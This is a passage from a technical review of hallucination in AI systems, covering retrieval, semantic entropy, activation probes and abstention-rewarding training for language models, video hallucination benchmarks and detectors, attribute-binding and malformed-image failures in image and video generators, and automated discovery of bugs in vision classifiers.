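Artificial Analysis applies a stricter rule to legal work. In its version of a benchmark from the legal software company Harvey, agents draft documents from a set of source files and receive no credit for a task if they make a single material hallucination. The rule suits legal work because one invented precedent can make an otherwise good brief unusable.

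### Retrieval

Retrieval is the most direct remedy for missing knowledge. The system turns the question into a search query, finds passages in a database or on the web, and adds them to the prompt for the model to use in its answer. Hu and colleagues found that most models stopped confusing similar scientists once the prompt contained both profiles, but in practice the system has to find the right passages itself.

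In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) put more than 200 legal questions to commercial tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters that search case law. The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions, compared with 43% for GPT-4 without retrieval. Some answers cited real cases that did not support the claim. These errors are harder to notice than invented cases, because a quick check will show that the cited case exists.

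A search can also fail because the model does not know what to look for. The announcement of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* benchmark (2025) gives the example of a question about "MCP" in which the user clearly means the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools. A model that has never learned the term may search for "Multi Client Persistence" and retrieve nothing useful.

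Retrieving unhelpful passages can cause more errors than retrieving none. In *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), Google's open model Gemma answered 10.2% of questions incorrectly when it had no passages, and 66.1% when it had passages that lacked the necessary information. The additional text made the model much less likely to abstain. A retrieval system therefore needs a way to detect when its search has failed.

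### Agreement among several answers

One way to detect a guess is to ask a model the same question several times. If the model has learned the answer, its replies should agree in meaning even when the wording varies. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a measure called semantic entropy in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models Using Semantic Entropy*.

The system samples perhaps ten answers to a question x, with some randomness in the choice of words. A second model then compares the answers and puts two of them in the same group if each implies the other. The probability p(c | x) of a group c is the total probability of the answers in it, rescaled so that all groups add up to 1. Semantic entropy is

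SE(x) = − Σ_c p(c | x) · log p(c | x)

If the model's probabilities are not available, the share of answers in each group can replace them. Suppose eight of ten answers name Paris, each in a different sentence, and two name Rome. The shares are 0.8 and 0.2, and the entropy is about 0.50 with natural logarithms. If the ten answers named ten different cities, the entropy would be 2.30. A measure based on exact wording would treat the eight sentences about Paris as disagreement.

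Farquhar and colleagues tested how well semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's answers to the same question vary in meaning, separates right answers from wrong ones. Averaged over 30 combinations of models and tasks, it scored 0.79 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while entropy over exact wording scored 0.69. A developer can use semantic entropy to withhold the least consistent answers, but this requires generating ten answers instead of one and comparing them.

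Semantic entropy cannot detect an error that the model repeats every time. A model that has learned a common misconception will give ten consistent wrong answers, so the semantic entropy will be zero. This is also why such detectors failed in the cases Hu and colleagues studied, where models confused one scientist with another.

### Probes of internal activations

Generating an answer once and inspecting the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, is cheaper. A probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as its input. The simplest kind computes

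P(false) = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the list of activations at some layer, and σ turns any number into a probability. To find the weights w and the constant b, researchers label many of the model's statements as true or false and train the probe to tell them apart. The language model itself does not change.

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations while the model was still writing. Another model labeled the training data by checking each item through web search. On long answers from Llama 3.3 70B, the probes scored 0.90 on the same scale from chance to perfect, against 0.71 for semantic entropy. Semantic entropy is difficult to apply to long answers because two of them can agree on one fact and disagree on the next.

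The main weakness of probes is that they may not work on new kinds of questions. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs Know More Than They Show* that probes trained on one dataset often failed on others. This suggests that models have no single internal signal of truth that a probe could detect on every kind of question. Probes also require access to the model's activations, so outside users cannot add them to a closed model.

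### Training that rewards abstention

Developers can also change the reward used in reinforcement learning. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave models 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error, the same values that AA-Omniscience uses. It reported 28.9% less hallucination than with ordinary reinforcement learning. This scoring rewards a fixed degree of caution, and Moon's experiment suggests that a model trained this way may not adjust when a user wants more or less caution.

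An alternative is to have the model state its confidence and leave the threshold to a separate program. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give an answer together with a confidence q between 0 and 1. The reward was

R = y − (q − y)²

where y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer with a confidence of 0.9 earns −0.81, and the same answer with a confidence of 0.1 earns −0.01. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward is highest when q equals p, so honest confidence is the best policy. At that point the average reward is p², which means that the model still gains by finding better answers.

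On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.37 after training with a reward that scored answers as right or wrong, and 0.03 with the new reward, while accuracy hardly changed. The gap remained considerably larger on unfamiliar types of questions, where users most need a warning that an answer may be wrong.

Other training can undo such gains. Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) found in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* that standard reinforcement learning on solvable problems could reduce refusals of unanswerable ones by more than 80%. Such training gives a model no examples of problems without an answer. Replacing a tenth of the training data with unanswerable mathematics problems restored much of the lost tendency to refuse.

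### When language overrides the picture

Models that take images or video can also hallucinate about what these show. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *No Place to Hide*, attribute many errors about video to an imbalance in training, since the language part of a model has usually been trained much more than the visual part. The model can then answer based on the language part's expectations, or language priors, instead of the video. For example, a person holding a knife beside an onion is usually about to chop it, so a model may report chopping even if the person in the clip puts the knife away.

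Huang and colleagues generated 1,000 pairs of videos with very similar backgrounds but different actions, objects or order of events, which makes it harder for a model to answer correctly from the setting alone. They scored the multiple-choice questions with F1, a combined measure of missed and mistaken answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best of the 15 models, scoring 67.3, compared with 89.2 for people.

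Another benchmark, VideoHallucer, pairs a question about something in a video with one that contains a false detail. *Beneath the Scores* (Gong, Sun and Liu, 2026) reports tests in which EVA, an open video agent, correctly answered 88% of the factual questions but only 46% of those with a false detail, and got both right in 39% of the pairs. A model that tends to agree with whatever the question implies would produce this pattern.

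Contrastive decoding tries to correct for language priors while the model is writing. The system computes the score z(w) of each possible next token w from the real video, and a second score z⁻(w) from a version with weakened visual information. It then combines them:

z̃(w) = (1 + α) · z(w) − α · z⁻(w)

The formula has the same form as classifier-free guidance in image generators, and it amplifies the video's effect on each word's score. Suppose "chops" scores 3.0 with the real video and 2.9 with the weakened one, while the correct "drops" scores 2.6 and 1.5. With α = 1, "chops" gets 6.0 − 2.9 = 3.1 and "drops" gets 5.2 − 1.5 = 3.7, so the correct word now scores higher. Another rule excludes tokens to which the original model gave a very low probability.

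The result depends on how the system weakens the video. Earlier methods removed frames or played them backwards. *Mitigating Video Hallucinations via Attention-Guided Representation Perturbation* (Cai, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) instead uses gradients to alter the video's internal representation so that the model attends less to the video. In a comparison with four other methods on four small open models and four benchmarks, this method came first in 12 of the 16 model-benchmark pairs.

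The method's gains varied widely. On a benchmark of mistaken events, it raised one model's score from 32.9% to 52.2%. On VideoHallucer, it slightly lowered the same model's score, and every other method that Cai and colleagues tried on that model also lowered it. The strongest model in the experiment improved only from 52.0% to 53.3% on VideoHallucer.

A model may never process the relevant moment of a long video. Gong and colleagues tested three systems on 2,522 questions about videos with a median length of 26 minutes. The evidence typically lasted ten seconds. They gave the systems either the correct segment or a random one of the same length. The correct segment raised accuracy by about 17 to 18 points, to between 47% and 49%. The two systems that choose segments themselves achieved only about a quarter of that gain.

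Gong and colleagues found that removing frames from the correct segment did little harm to performance, but replacing them with plausible frames from elsewhere in the video caused a clearer drop. Irrelevant passages affect text models similarly. They also found that the video did not support 42% to 65% of the answers marked correct, so accuracy alone can greatly overstate a system's understanding.

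### Testing the detectors

Automatic detectors could catch such errors if they were reliable. *Can We Trust Video Hallucination Detectors?* (Chen, Mahmood and Dras, 2026) introduces a benchmark, VidHalLoc, to test their reliability. It has 2,000 samples from 1,090 videos, divided equally among eight types of error, such as wrong objects, miscounted items, reversed events and mistaken camera movements. Each sample contains a true answer and a false one that differs in a single detail. A detector succeeds only if it accepts the true answer and rejects the false one, so guessing at random on each answer would succeed 25% of the time.

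Chen and colleagues tested fifteen methods. Four were dedicated hallucination detectors, and the best of these, FIFA, succeeded on 34.63% of samples. It breaks an answer into facts and checks each against the video, so a mistake in either step can make the result wrong. The other eleven methods were general video models and agents that the researchers used as judges. Gemini 3 Flash did best with 83.63%, followed by the open model Qwen3.6-27B with 81.00%.

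Two of the dedicated detectors, PAC-S and EMScore, scored far below chance, at 7.25% and 6.50%. Both use CLIP embeddings to measure how well a text matches a video. PAC-S accepted 48% of the true answers and rejected 57% of the false ones. If those verdicts were independent, it would have judged both answers in a pair correctly about 27% of the time. Its much lower score means it usually gave both answers the same verdict, as expected when changing a detail barely changes the embedding. Neither detector solved any captioning sample about the order of events.

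General models also had more trouble with movement and time than with objects. Gemini 3 Flash succeeded on only 56% of the captioning samples about actions. Its overall lead makes it a better judge than the dedicated detectors, but its judgments about descriptions of actions would still need human review.

VidHalLoc's published percentages are consistent with a test on 800 samples, 100 for each type of error, not all 2,000. The clips last about a minute on average, and real answers may contain several errors at once. Users may also not encounter the error types in equal proportions. VidHalLoc is therefore a more reliable guide to which errors a detector misses than to how many it would miss in use.

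## How image and video generators depart from their prompts

Image and video generators can depart from a prompt in two ways. They can leave out or confuse something in the prompt, for example by drawing a green car and a red tree when the prompt was for a red car and a green tree. They can also add something the user didn't request. Most tests check only for omissions and mix-ups.

### Additions

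In *Hallucination as an Upper Bound*, Kasaei and Rohban (2025) use "hallucination" only for content that a generator adds without being prompted, which they divide into objects, attributes and relations. A prompt for a bowl of apples may also produce oranges, an added object. "A doctor" may always produce a man in a white coat, which adds attributes, and "a man and a dog" may always show the man holding a leash, which adds a relation. The generator fills the scene with what usually appears in such pictures, much as a video model outputs "chopping" when it detects a knife beside an onion.

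An alignment score, the usual grade for a generated image, misses these additions because it starts from the prompt. If O is the set of things the prompt names and G the set of things in the image, the score is in effect

|O ∩ G| / |O|

An image of a horse in a field with a rider and two dogs gets full marks for alignment with the prompt "a horse in a field", because objects the prompt doesn't mention don't affect the score. Kasaei and Rohban therefore describe alignment as a lower bound on what an image should contain and call for an upper bound as well.

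The proposal works better for objects than for attributes. A prompt can mention a horse without giving its colour, but a picture of the horse has to show one, so counting every unrequested attribute would mean that every picture of a horse contains a hallucination. Unrequested attributes are better judged across many images. If 97 out of 100 pictures generated from the prompt "a doctor" show men, the generator strongly favours one gender even though the prompt specified none. The paper does not measure how common any of these additions are. Other papers, including the one that introduced the video benchmark discussed below, use "hallucination" for both additions and failures to follow the prompt.

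### Text encoders that lose track of the words

Mix-ups often begin in the text encoder. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025) tested whether CLIP could match an image of two objects to the right caption rather than one with the attributes swapped. CLIP chose correctly 50% to 56% of the time on three synthetic datasets, where guessing would give 50%.

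They then trained small classifiers to read an attribute of a given object, such as its colour, from a single embedding. On combinations absent from their training data, the classifiers were right at least 95% of the time for image embeddings and 99% for caption embeddings. Both embeddings therefore contain information about which attribute belongs to which object, but comparing them does not use this information. A simple linear transformation of the caption embeddings recovered much of the information.

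Generators such as the original Stable Diffusion use the text encoder's separate output for each word rather than one embedding for the whole caption, which creates a further problem. *Magnet* (2024) explains that OpenAI trained CLIP to match only the output at the end of the text with an image, so the outputs for individual words received no direct supervision. Each output can also reflect only its own word and the words before it. In an example from *Training-Free Structured Diffusion Guidance for Compositional Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2022), the output for "red" carried enough of an earlier "green" to fill part of the picture with solid green.

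Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux, two generators released in 2024, supplement CLIP with T5, a language model that Google trained only on text. T5 is less likely than CLIP to link a noun with the wrong adjective, according to *Improving Compositional Attribute Binding in Text-to-Image Generative Models via Enhanced Text Embeddings* (2024). Even with a better encoding of the prompt, a generator can still produce an incorrect image.

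In *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers*, Wang, Fan and Pan (2026) trained small generators from scratch to study spatial relations. Each prompt described two coloured shapes and their relative positions, such as a red square above a blue circle. One generator received the prompt as encoded by T5. Another received a fixed random vector for each word along with the word's position in the prompt, and a third received the random vectors without the word positions.

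The third generator drew the right colours and shapes about as often as the second, but combined them correctly in 41.5% of images, compared with 85.5% for the second. Without positions, a prompt for a red square above a blue circle is the same as one for a blue circle above a red square. Correct placement fell from 84.3% to 20.7%.

The generator that used T5 placed the shapes correctly in 80.8% of images. Adding "the" before the second shape reduced this to 49.8%, although the colours and shapes were right more often than before. The same change did not harm the generator that used random vectors and positions. T5 mixes information from the whole sentence into its output for each word, and the generator had learned to read the spatial relation mainly from T5's output for the name of the second shape. Hiding the word "above" from the generator therefore had little effect. Adding "the" slightly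 changed T5's output for the second shape, and the generator placed the shapes as if the relation had changed.

Commercial generators are trained on many captions containing "the", so they probably do not have this particular fault. The experiment shows how a generator can fail to use an encoding correctly even when it contains all the necessary information. *ORCA* (Hemmat, Sanian and colleagues, 2026) identifies the same problem in generators that combine CLIP with T5. Ordinary training rewards a generator for removing noise but does not directly reward it for connecting T5's encoding of the sentence with the layout of the picture.

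Their remedy adds a second term to the training loss:

L = L_diff + λ · E‖z(x) − Kᵀh‖²

L_diff is the usual loss, h is the generator's internal state, and z(x) is a separate vision model's compressed description of the real training image. The matrix K selects which directions in h to compare with that description. K depends on the difference between the T5 and CLIP embeddings, which should reflect what CLIP leaves out. The extra term is used only during training, so it does not slow down generation.

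The method helped most with attributes, spatial relations and scenes with several objects. On GenEval, a benchmark of such prompts, a generator with 458 million weights scored 0.291 out of 1 after 200,000 training steps, more than any competing method achieved after 400,000. The score is still low. The experiments show that small generators learn faster with the extra term, but not whether it would improve a large commercial one.

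### Attention to the wrong object

The generator uses the encoded words through cross-attention. For each patch i of the image and each word j, it computes a weight

aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ/√d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ/√d)

where qᵢ is a list of d numbers calculated from the patch and kⱼ one calculated from the word. The patch then receives a mixture of information from all the words in proportion to these weights. Suppose a patch on a car gives a weight of 0.5 to "car", 0.4 to "green" and 0.1 to "red". The car will probably turn out green even if the prompt asked for a red one. Shapes can go astray in the same way. In one image from the 2022 paper on structured guidance, the weights for "bird" were high around the mouth of a bear, and the bear grew something like a beak.

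*Object-Attribute Binding in Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) describes a direct way to apply each adjective to the right noun. A parser matches adjectives to nouns, and a first pass of generation records where each noun has high weights. In a second pass, the system sets an adjective's score to minus infinity wherever its noun has low weight. Since exp(−∞) is 0, the "red" in "a red car" can then affect only the region of the car. The method depends on the first pass finding the car, and it doubles the computation.

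Whether such corrections help depends on the text encoder. *CCG Diffusion* (2026) compared correcting attention with rewriting the prompt to state where each object should go. Correcting attention tended to contribute more in Stable Diffusion, whose text encoder is CLIP, while rewriting contributed more in Sana, which uses the language model Gemma. For colours, rewriting helped Stable Diffusion only about a third as much as it helped Sana, presumably because CLIP could not represent the added instructions well.

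Newer generators still make such mistakes on unusual combinations. In *TexTailor* (2026), Qwen Image failed on "A blue cloud and a white sky", which reverses the usual colours. The paper's method, which adjusts the text's influence during generation, produced the right picture. With rare subjects, however, the method sometimes got the attributes right but damaged the object, as in a picture of a dog without a body.

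### Mode interpolation

Some malformed pictures, such as a hand with six fingers, still match every word of the prompt. In *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024) attribute such pictures to mode interpolation. A mode is a peak in the distribution of the training data, and a diffusion model interpolates when it generates an image that lies between two modes, where there were no training examples.

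A distribution with two peaks shows how this can happen. Suppose each training "image" is a single number, either −1 or 1 with equal probability. The network receives a noisy version x = x₀ + sε, where s is the amount of noise, and has to estimate the original. Its best estimate on average is

x̂₀ = tanh(x/s²)

At s = 1 this function rises gently. An input near 0 could easily have come from either number, so an estimate near 0 is correct. Once the noise falls to s = 0.1, the function is almost a step, so an input of −0.02 should give −0.96 and 0.02 should give 0.96.

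Neural networks tend to learn a smoother curve than this. If the network learns tanh(10x) instead of tanh(100x), the input 0.02 gives 0.20. The sample is then pushed too weakly towards 1, and generation can end in the gap, at a number that never occurs in the training data.

Aithal and colleagues observed this effect in data with three narrow peaks at 1, 2 and 3. They trained a diffusion model on 50,000 examples, drew 100 million samples and found some in the gaps between the peaks. Fewer samples landed there when they used more training data or more denoising steps, or moved the peaks further apart. When they replaced the network's output with the exact mathematical function, none did. This is strong evidence that smoothing causes the problem in this simple setting.

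The researchers then trained a model on small pictures in which a triangle, a square and a pentagon could each appear at most once. About 5% of the generated pictures contained two of the same shape. The network seems to have interpolated in its internal representation, since two complete squares are not a blend of pixels from two training pictures. When they trained new models on the output of earlier ones, the share of impossible pictures grew rapidly from one generation to the next.

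A model trained on 5,000 clear photographs of hands generated some hands with six to eight fingers. This weakens the common explanation that generators draw hands badly because hands in ordinary photographs are small or partly hidden. It does not prove that mode interpolation is the cause, because nobody can calculate the exact function for photographs and repeat the decisive test. Aithal and colleagues present mode interpolation only as a hypothesis for large text-to-image generators.

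### Filtering and steering malformed images

When a sample is stuck between two peaks, the network's estimate of the finished image tends to keep changing late in the process. Aithal and colleagues measured the variance of these estimates and discarded samples with high values. On the artificial datasets, this removed at least 95% of the hallucinations and kept at least 95% of the valid samples. On about 130 images of hands that they had labelled themselves, it removed 80% of the malformed hands but also 19% of the normal ones.

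The filter did much worse in *Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance* (Triaridis, Graikos and colleagues, 2025). Using it to discard a tenth of the images reduced the number of hallucinations by 9% to 18% on three datasets. Discarding a tenth at random would reduce it by 10% on average. The experiments used a different diffusion model, so the variance threshold may not carry over easily from one model to another.

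Their own method steers an image while it is forming. At each step a classifier estimates which mode the unfinished image is closest to, and the system pushes the image towards that mode:

ŝ(xₜ) = s(xₜ) + λ · ∇ log p(c* | xₜ)

Here s is the network's normal direction of travel, c* is the target, meaning the currently most likely mode, and λ sets the strength of the push. The target can change from step to step. This method reduced hallucinations by 74% and 73% on two sets of shapes and by 45% on hands. Ordinary guidance, which fixes the target from the start, reduced them by 11% on one of the shape sets and 18% on hands, but slightly increased them on the other shape set.

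Text prompts have no ready-made list of modes, so the researchers had a language model write more specific versions of each prompt. For "a horse in a field", one version has the horse galloping and another has it lying down. A vision-language model examines the unfinished picture and picks the closest version, which replaces the original prompt. In a test of Stable Diffusion 2.1, the share of images that 18 participants considered malformed fell from 52.7% to 45.3%, a far smaller improvement than on the artificial data.

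Steering can also reduce variety. On ImageNet, the best setting raised precision, the share of generated images that resemble real ones, from 0.53 to 0.77. Recall, which measures how much of the variety of real images the generator covers, fell from 0.61 to 0.52. *Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models* (Bhosale, Devulapally and colleagues, 2026) reports that the method causes mode collapse, in which a generator produces only a few kinds of image.

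They change the training instead, adding a penalty when the network's output varies too smoothly. The justification is a bound on how much probability a model must assign to a point x at a distance δ from the real data:

p(x) ≥ C · exp(−Sδ − Lδ²/2)

C is the lowest probability density at the edge of the real data, S is the largest value the network's output can take, and L is how sharply that output can change. The smaller L is, the more probability the model must put into the gap. This is only a minimum, so a larger L allows for fewer hallucinations but does not guarantee fewer. In experiments, the penalty reduced hallucinations by up to about 25%. Bhosale and colleagues also check for memorisation, because a generator could avoid impossible images by copying its training images.

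### Which prompts fail most often

*FineGRAIN* (Hayes, Goldblum and colleagues, 2025) compares these failures across five open image generators. It covers 27 failure modes, sorted into 11 overlapping groups, with 25 to 30 prompts for each mode. The researchers wrote the prompts by hand, starting from user complaints rather than an automated search for failures. Each generator produced an image for every prompt, and people marked each image as a success or a failure.

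The percentages below are success rates for three of the five generators.

| Failure mode | Flux | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Stable Diffusion XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours on the right objects | 93 | 97 | 40 |
| Shapes on the right objects | 60 | 50 | 3 |
| Spatial relations | 50 | 23 | 10 |
| Negation | 25 | 46 | 46 |
| Physics | 43 | 17 | 17 |
| Reversal of a normal relation | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Number of objects | 0 | 0 | 0 |
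| Long text | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of all 27 | 51 | 40 | 21 |

Colour was the easiest category for four of the five generators. The exception was Stable Diffusion XL, the only one that relies on CLIP without T5. This fits the explanation based on text encoders, although the generators differ in many other ways. Negation does not follow the pattern, since Flux did worse on it than the older Stable Diffusion XL.

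All five generators failed every prompt that involved counting or long text, partly because the prompts were demanding. One asked for exactly two red apples and three yellow bananas on a plate. In a separate test with adjustable difficulty, Flux succeeded on 66% of prompts for one object, 10% for two and 3% for three. *Right Looks, Wrong Reasons* (2025), a survey of such errors, reports that counting errors grow with the number of objects requested. Stable Diffusion 3.5 rendered 92% of three-token texts correctly, but only 28% of ten-token texts and none with 20 or more tokens.

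Hayes and colleagues designed the prompts to provoke failures, so the rates are weak evidence about everyday use. The generators also date from 2023 and 2024, so the scores don't measure current products.

Human grading is slow, so the researchers also built an automatic judge. A language model turns the prompt into a question, such as how many dogs are in the picture. A vision-language model answers it from the image, and the language model compares the answer with the prompt. On prompts where some generators succeeded and others failed, the judge agreed with people 67.4% of the time. VQAScore, an established measure that estimates how likely an image is to match a given text, agreed 57.7% of the time.

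One prompt described a person hitting a drum with sand on it. Only Stable Diffusion 3.5 showed the sand flying up, but VQAScore ranked its image third of five and a CLIP-based score ranked it last. The new judge identified it correctly. Asking an open question helps, because vision-language models were more likely to approve an image when they had read the prompt. The judge did well on counting and long text, but these are weak tests because every generator failed in both categories, so a program that always answered "failure" would also have agreed with people. On surreal scenes, the judge disagreed with people more than half the time.

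### Scene changes and text in video

Video generators share these weaknesses. *VMDT* (Potter, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven of them on 1,650 prompts as part of a benchmark that also covers safety, fairness, privacy and adversarial robustness. The prompts test objects, attributes, actions, counting and spatial relations in seven scenarios. Some scenarios add irrelevant or misleading details, for example, and others require a caption or a change of scene.

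Luma had the highest average accuracy, 67.6%, followed by Pika with 63.0%. The other five scored between 35.7% and 49.0%. Luma and Pika are closed commercial products, but so is Nova Reel, which scored only 45.9%. The choice of prompts may also have contributed to the gap. Potter and colleagues chose them partly by testing surrogate models, which can make a benchmark especially hard for generators that resemble the surrogates.

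On prompts that required written text, Luma scored highest at 59.7%, while CogVideoX-5B scored 2.9% and OpenSora 1.2 scored 0.4%. Scene changes were difficult even for the two leading generators. Luma's accuracy fell to 45.5%, slightly below that of two open generators, and Pika scored highest at 53.7%. Accuracy on counting and spatial relations averaged below 50% across all the generators, as it tends to for still images.

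The same benchmark tests 19 models that answer questions about videos. Within each family of these models, larger versions hallucinated less, with one exception. The best model, InternVL2.5-78B, answered about 65% of the questions correctly. Size did not solve the problem of misleading questions, on which the 19 models averaged 32.7%. The benchmark includes each generator in only one size, so it can't show whether larger generators also hallucinate less.

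An automatic judge graded five still frames from each generated video, and its scores had a correlation of 0.765 with human ratings. Five frames can show whether a dog is present but reveal little about how it moves, and the judge would miss a ball that passes through a table between two frames.

### Objects that merge, split or vanish

Errors of movement and persistence matter most when a generator animates an existing photograph. If a hotel turns a single picture of a room into a video, a window that appears as the camera moves would misrepresent the property. *HALLELUAI* (Sakpal, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for this kind of work at the travel company Expedia. The paper distinguishes invented structures, which are absent from the photograph, from failures to keep existing objects intact. Two glasses may fuse, one vase may split in two, or a chair may sink into the background.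 An object may also move without a cause or vanish while it should still be in the frame.

Their system compares each video with its source photograph. It tracks points across frames to check that the camera moves as the prompt specifies, and detects jitter or abrupt motion by measuring how far pixels shift. A vision-language model then lists the objects in the first frame, follows them through later frames in order, and rates each type of error from 1 to 10. The model has to allow for camera movement, because an object can leave the frame during a pan without vanishing from the scene.

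If a video fails, a planning program chooses a fix based on the error. It can reword the prompt, slow the camera, use a different photograph or switch to another generator. The cycle repeats until the video passes or the system reaches a limit on time or cost. Sakpal and colleagues report strong agreement between the system's assessments and those of creative experts.

Repeated generation also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. If every video has a serious error and the judge misses such errors 10% of the time, independently for each video, the chance that it accepts a faulty video within five attempts is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. The judge is especially likely to miss errors of movement, because the general video models that Chen and colleagues tested as judges had more trouble with movement than with objects.

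## How bugs are found automatically

A model can score well on average and still fail on almost every input of a certain kind. ImageNet, for example, has labelled photographs in 1,000 categories, one of which is "fly". Suppose a tenth of all fly photographs show the insect on a flower, and a classifier gets all of these wrong. If the categories are equally common, this lowers its overall accuracy by only a hundredth of a percentage point. ImageNet's usual test set has 50 photographs per category, so about five would reveal the problem. A classifier with 76% accuracy makes about 12,000 errors on the whole set, so nobody is likely to notice those five.

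A description such as "flies on flowers" is more useful to a developer than a list of 12,000 errors, provided that the classifier also fails on new pictures that fit the description. The developer can then estimate how many users the bug will affect, warn them or collect more training data. Hayes and colleagues started from user complaints, whereas automated methods look for failures that nobody has reported yet.

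### Turning errors into descriptions

In *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022) presented one of the first methods to produce such descriptions. They mainly tested ResNet-50, a classifier design from 2015, so the failure rates are of historical interest, but the method needs only the classifier's outputs and also works with other designs.

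Let f be the classifier, y the true label and z a description in words. The description identifies a bug if

P(f(x) ≠ y | y, z) > P(f(x) ≠ y | y)

In words, the classifier errs more often on images of y that fit the description than on images of y in general.

To estimate the general error rate, the researchers used Google's Imagen to generate pictures from a plain prompt such as "a realistic photograph of a fly (insect)", then ran the classifier on them. They ignored near misses, in which one of the classifier's top three guesses was close to the right answer. They grouped the remaining errors by the wrong label the classifier gave, then by visual similarity. They used Flamingo, a vision-language model, to caption the pictures in each group, and a program combined the sentences that best fitted the whole group.

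Each combined caption became a prompt for new pictures. If the classifier failed more often on these than on the original pictures, the caption described a bug. The researchers shortened successful captions by testing each sentence separately and dropping adjectives. For flies, a caption that mentioned a yellow flower and a blurred green background became "it is on a flower".

For the main experiment, they picked three categories at random and chose a wrong label for each by hand. They then generated pictures of each category until the classifier had given 20 of them the chosen label.

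| Category | Wrong label | Description found | Error rate without it | Error rate with it | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persian cat | Snow leopard | Green background | 0.00022% | 0.0032% | 14 times |
| Fly | Bee | On a flower | 0.0014% | 0.72% | 497 times |
| Crayfish | Chain-link fence | In a net | 0.00047% | 1.73% | 3,721 times |

Finding 20 flies labelled as bees took 1.4 million pictures with the plain prompt and about 2,800 with the flower prompt. The rates of such specific errors rose so sharply partly because these errors were rare to begin with. The rate of errors of any kind rose by a factor of six to nine, for example from 0.48% to 4.11% for flies.

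The descriptions also suggest causes. The classifier seems to treat a flower as evidence of a bee, and it cannot tell whether the crayfish or the net is the subject of the picture. Two vision transformers, which are more accurate than ResNet-50, had the same weakness to a smaller degree. A flower made them 114 and 13.5 times more likely to classify a fly as a bee, but their error rates with a flower were still only 0.023% and 0.0027%.

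### Checking against real photographs

The generator may cause a classifier's failure on generated pictures, so Wiles and colleagues tested the classifier on photographs, collecting 30 from Google Image Search for each of several queries. The classifier labelled two of the "fly on flower" photographs as bees and none of the "fly" photographs. For crayfish, it labelled four photographs as chain-link fences when the query included a net and none when it did not.

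A larger test covered another 36 pairs of true and wrong labels, with 100 photographs per query and five versions of ResNet-50. Only six pairs showed the expected increase in errors. For example, the classifiers labelled flying robins as hummingbirds in 10.3% of cases, compared with 1.1% for robins in general. For the other 30 pairs, the classifiers never made the predicted error, with or without the description.

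The researchers suggest that 100 photographs were too few. This is plausible for errors that occur about 1% of the time, but not for the most frequent ones. The original classifier misclassified 75% of generated images of white envelopes with a red dot as ping-pong balls, and 42% of those of fluffy white feather boas as Maltese dogs. Errors that common should have appeared among 100 photographs. Either the search returned pictures that didn't fit the description, or the generated pictures differed from real ones in some way that affected the classifier.

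Imagen also drew the wrong object for 1.45% of unambiguous prompts, twice the rate at which the classifier mistook flies on flowers for bees. One prompt for a saltshaker with a slice of lemon produced the lemon but no saltshaker. A classifier that finds no saltshaker in that image is correct, so a person has to check the images before counting a failure as a bug.

Other distortions affect how often a bug seems to occur. About one in 10,000 crayfish is blue in nature, but 9% of the generated ones were blue. Generated pictures were also easier to classify than real ones. The classifier failed on 0.48% of generated flies, compared with 8% of the flies in ImageNet's test set. The method can show that one description causes more errors than another, but it cannot predict how often a classifier will fail in use.

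The search can also miss worse bugs close to the ones it finds. For Persian cats, it produced a green background. The researchers then tried cats walking in snow, and the classifier misclassified them as snow leopards five times as often. Its total error rate was 8.15% in snow, compared with 0.64% on a green background. A search that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that a model has no bugs.

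### Prompts that make an object disappear

The same approach can test an image generator, with a classifier checking whether the requested object appears in the picture. In *Stable Diffusion is Unstable*, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) used gradients to choose words to add to a prompt or substitute for existing ones, much as attackers use gradients to alter pixels. The new prompt still had to name the object, and penalties kept it readable and close in meaning to the original. The search succeeded if a classifier based on CLIP no longer recognized the object in the picture.

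Across ImageNet's 1,000 categories, the search succeeded for 91.1% of short prompts ("a photo of" and the category) and 81.2% of longer ones. Random word changes succeeded for 79.2% of short prompts and 41.4% of longer ones. Short prompts were therefore fragile even to random changes, and the search made much more difference for longer prompts.

The researchers found four patterns in the successful prompts. One involves speed, because some objects take shape in fewer denoising steps than others. They measured the similarity s(t) between the picture with t steps left and the finished picture, and defined the speed as

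v(t) ≈ s(t) − s(t + 1)

The object that forms faster determines the image's outline, and the slower one may never appear. When "peafowl" replaced "peak" in a description of a mountain, the picture showed a peafowl and no mountain.

Objects with similar outlines tend to blend instead. The prompt "a silver salmon and a feather" produced a salmon-shaped feather. To test this explanation, Du and colleagues started generating a picture of a salmon, then switched the prompt to "a photo of a feather" after the first few steps. The generator turned the fish's outline into a feather. When they switched to "magician", no magician appeared, presumably because the outline did not fit one.

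Ambiguous words caused further failures. The prompt "a photo of a bat" produced the animal, but "a photo of a bat and a ball" produced a baseball bat. A word's position also mattered. In a long description of clogs, replacing "footwear" near the beginning with "pistol" produced a pistol, while replacing "Dutch" near the end still produced clogs.

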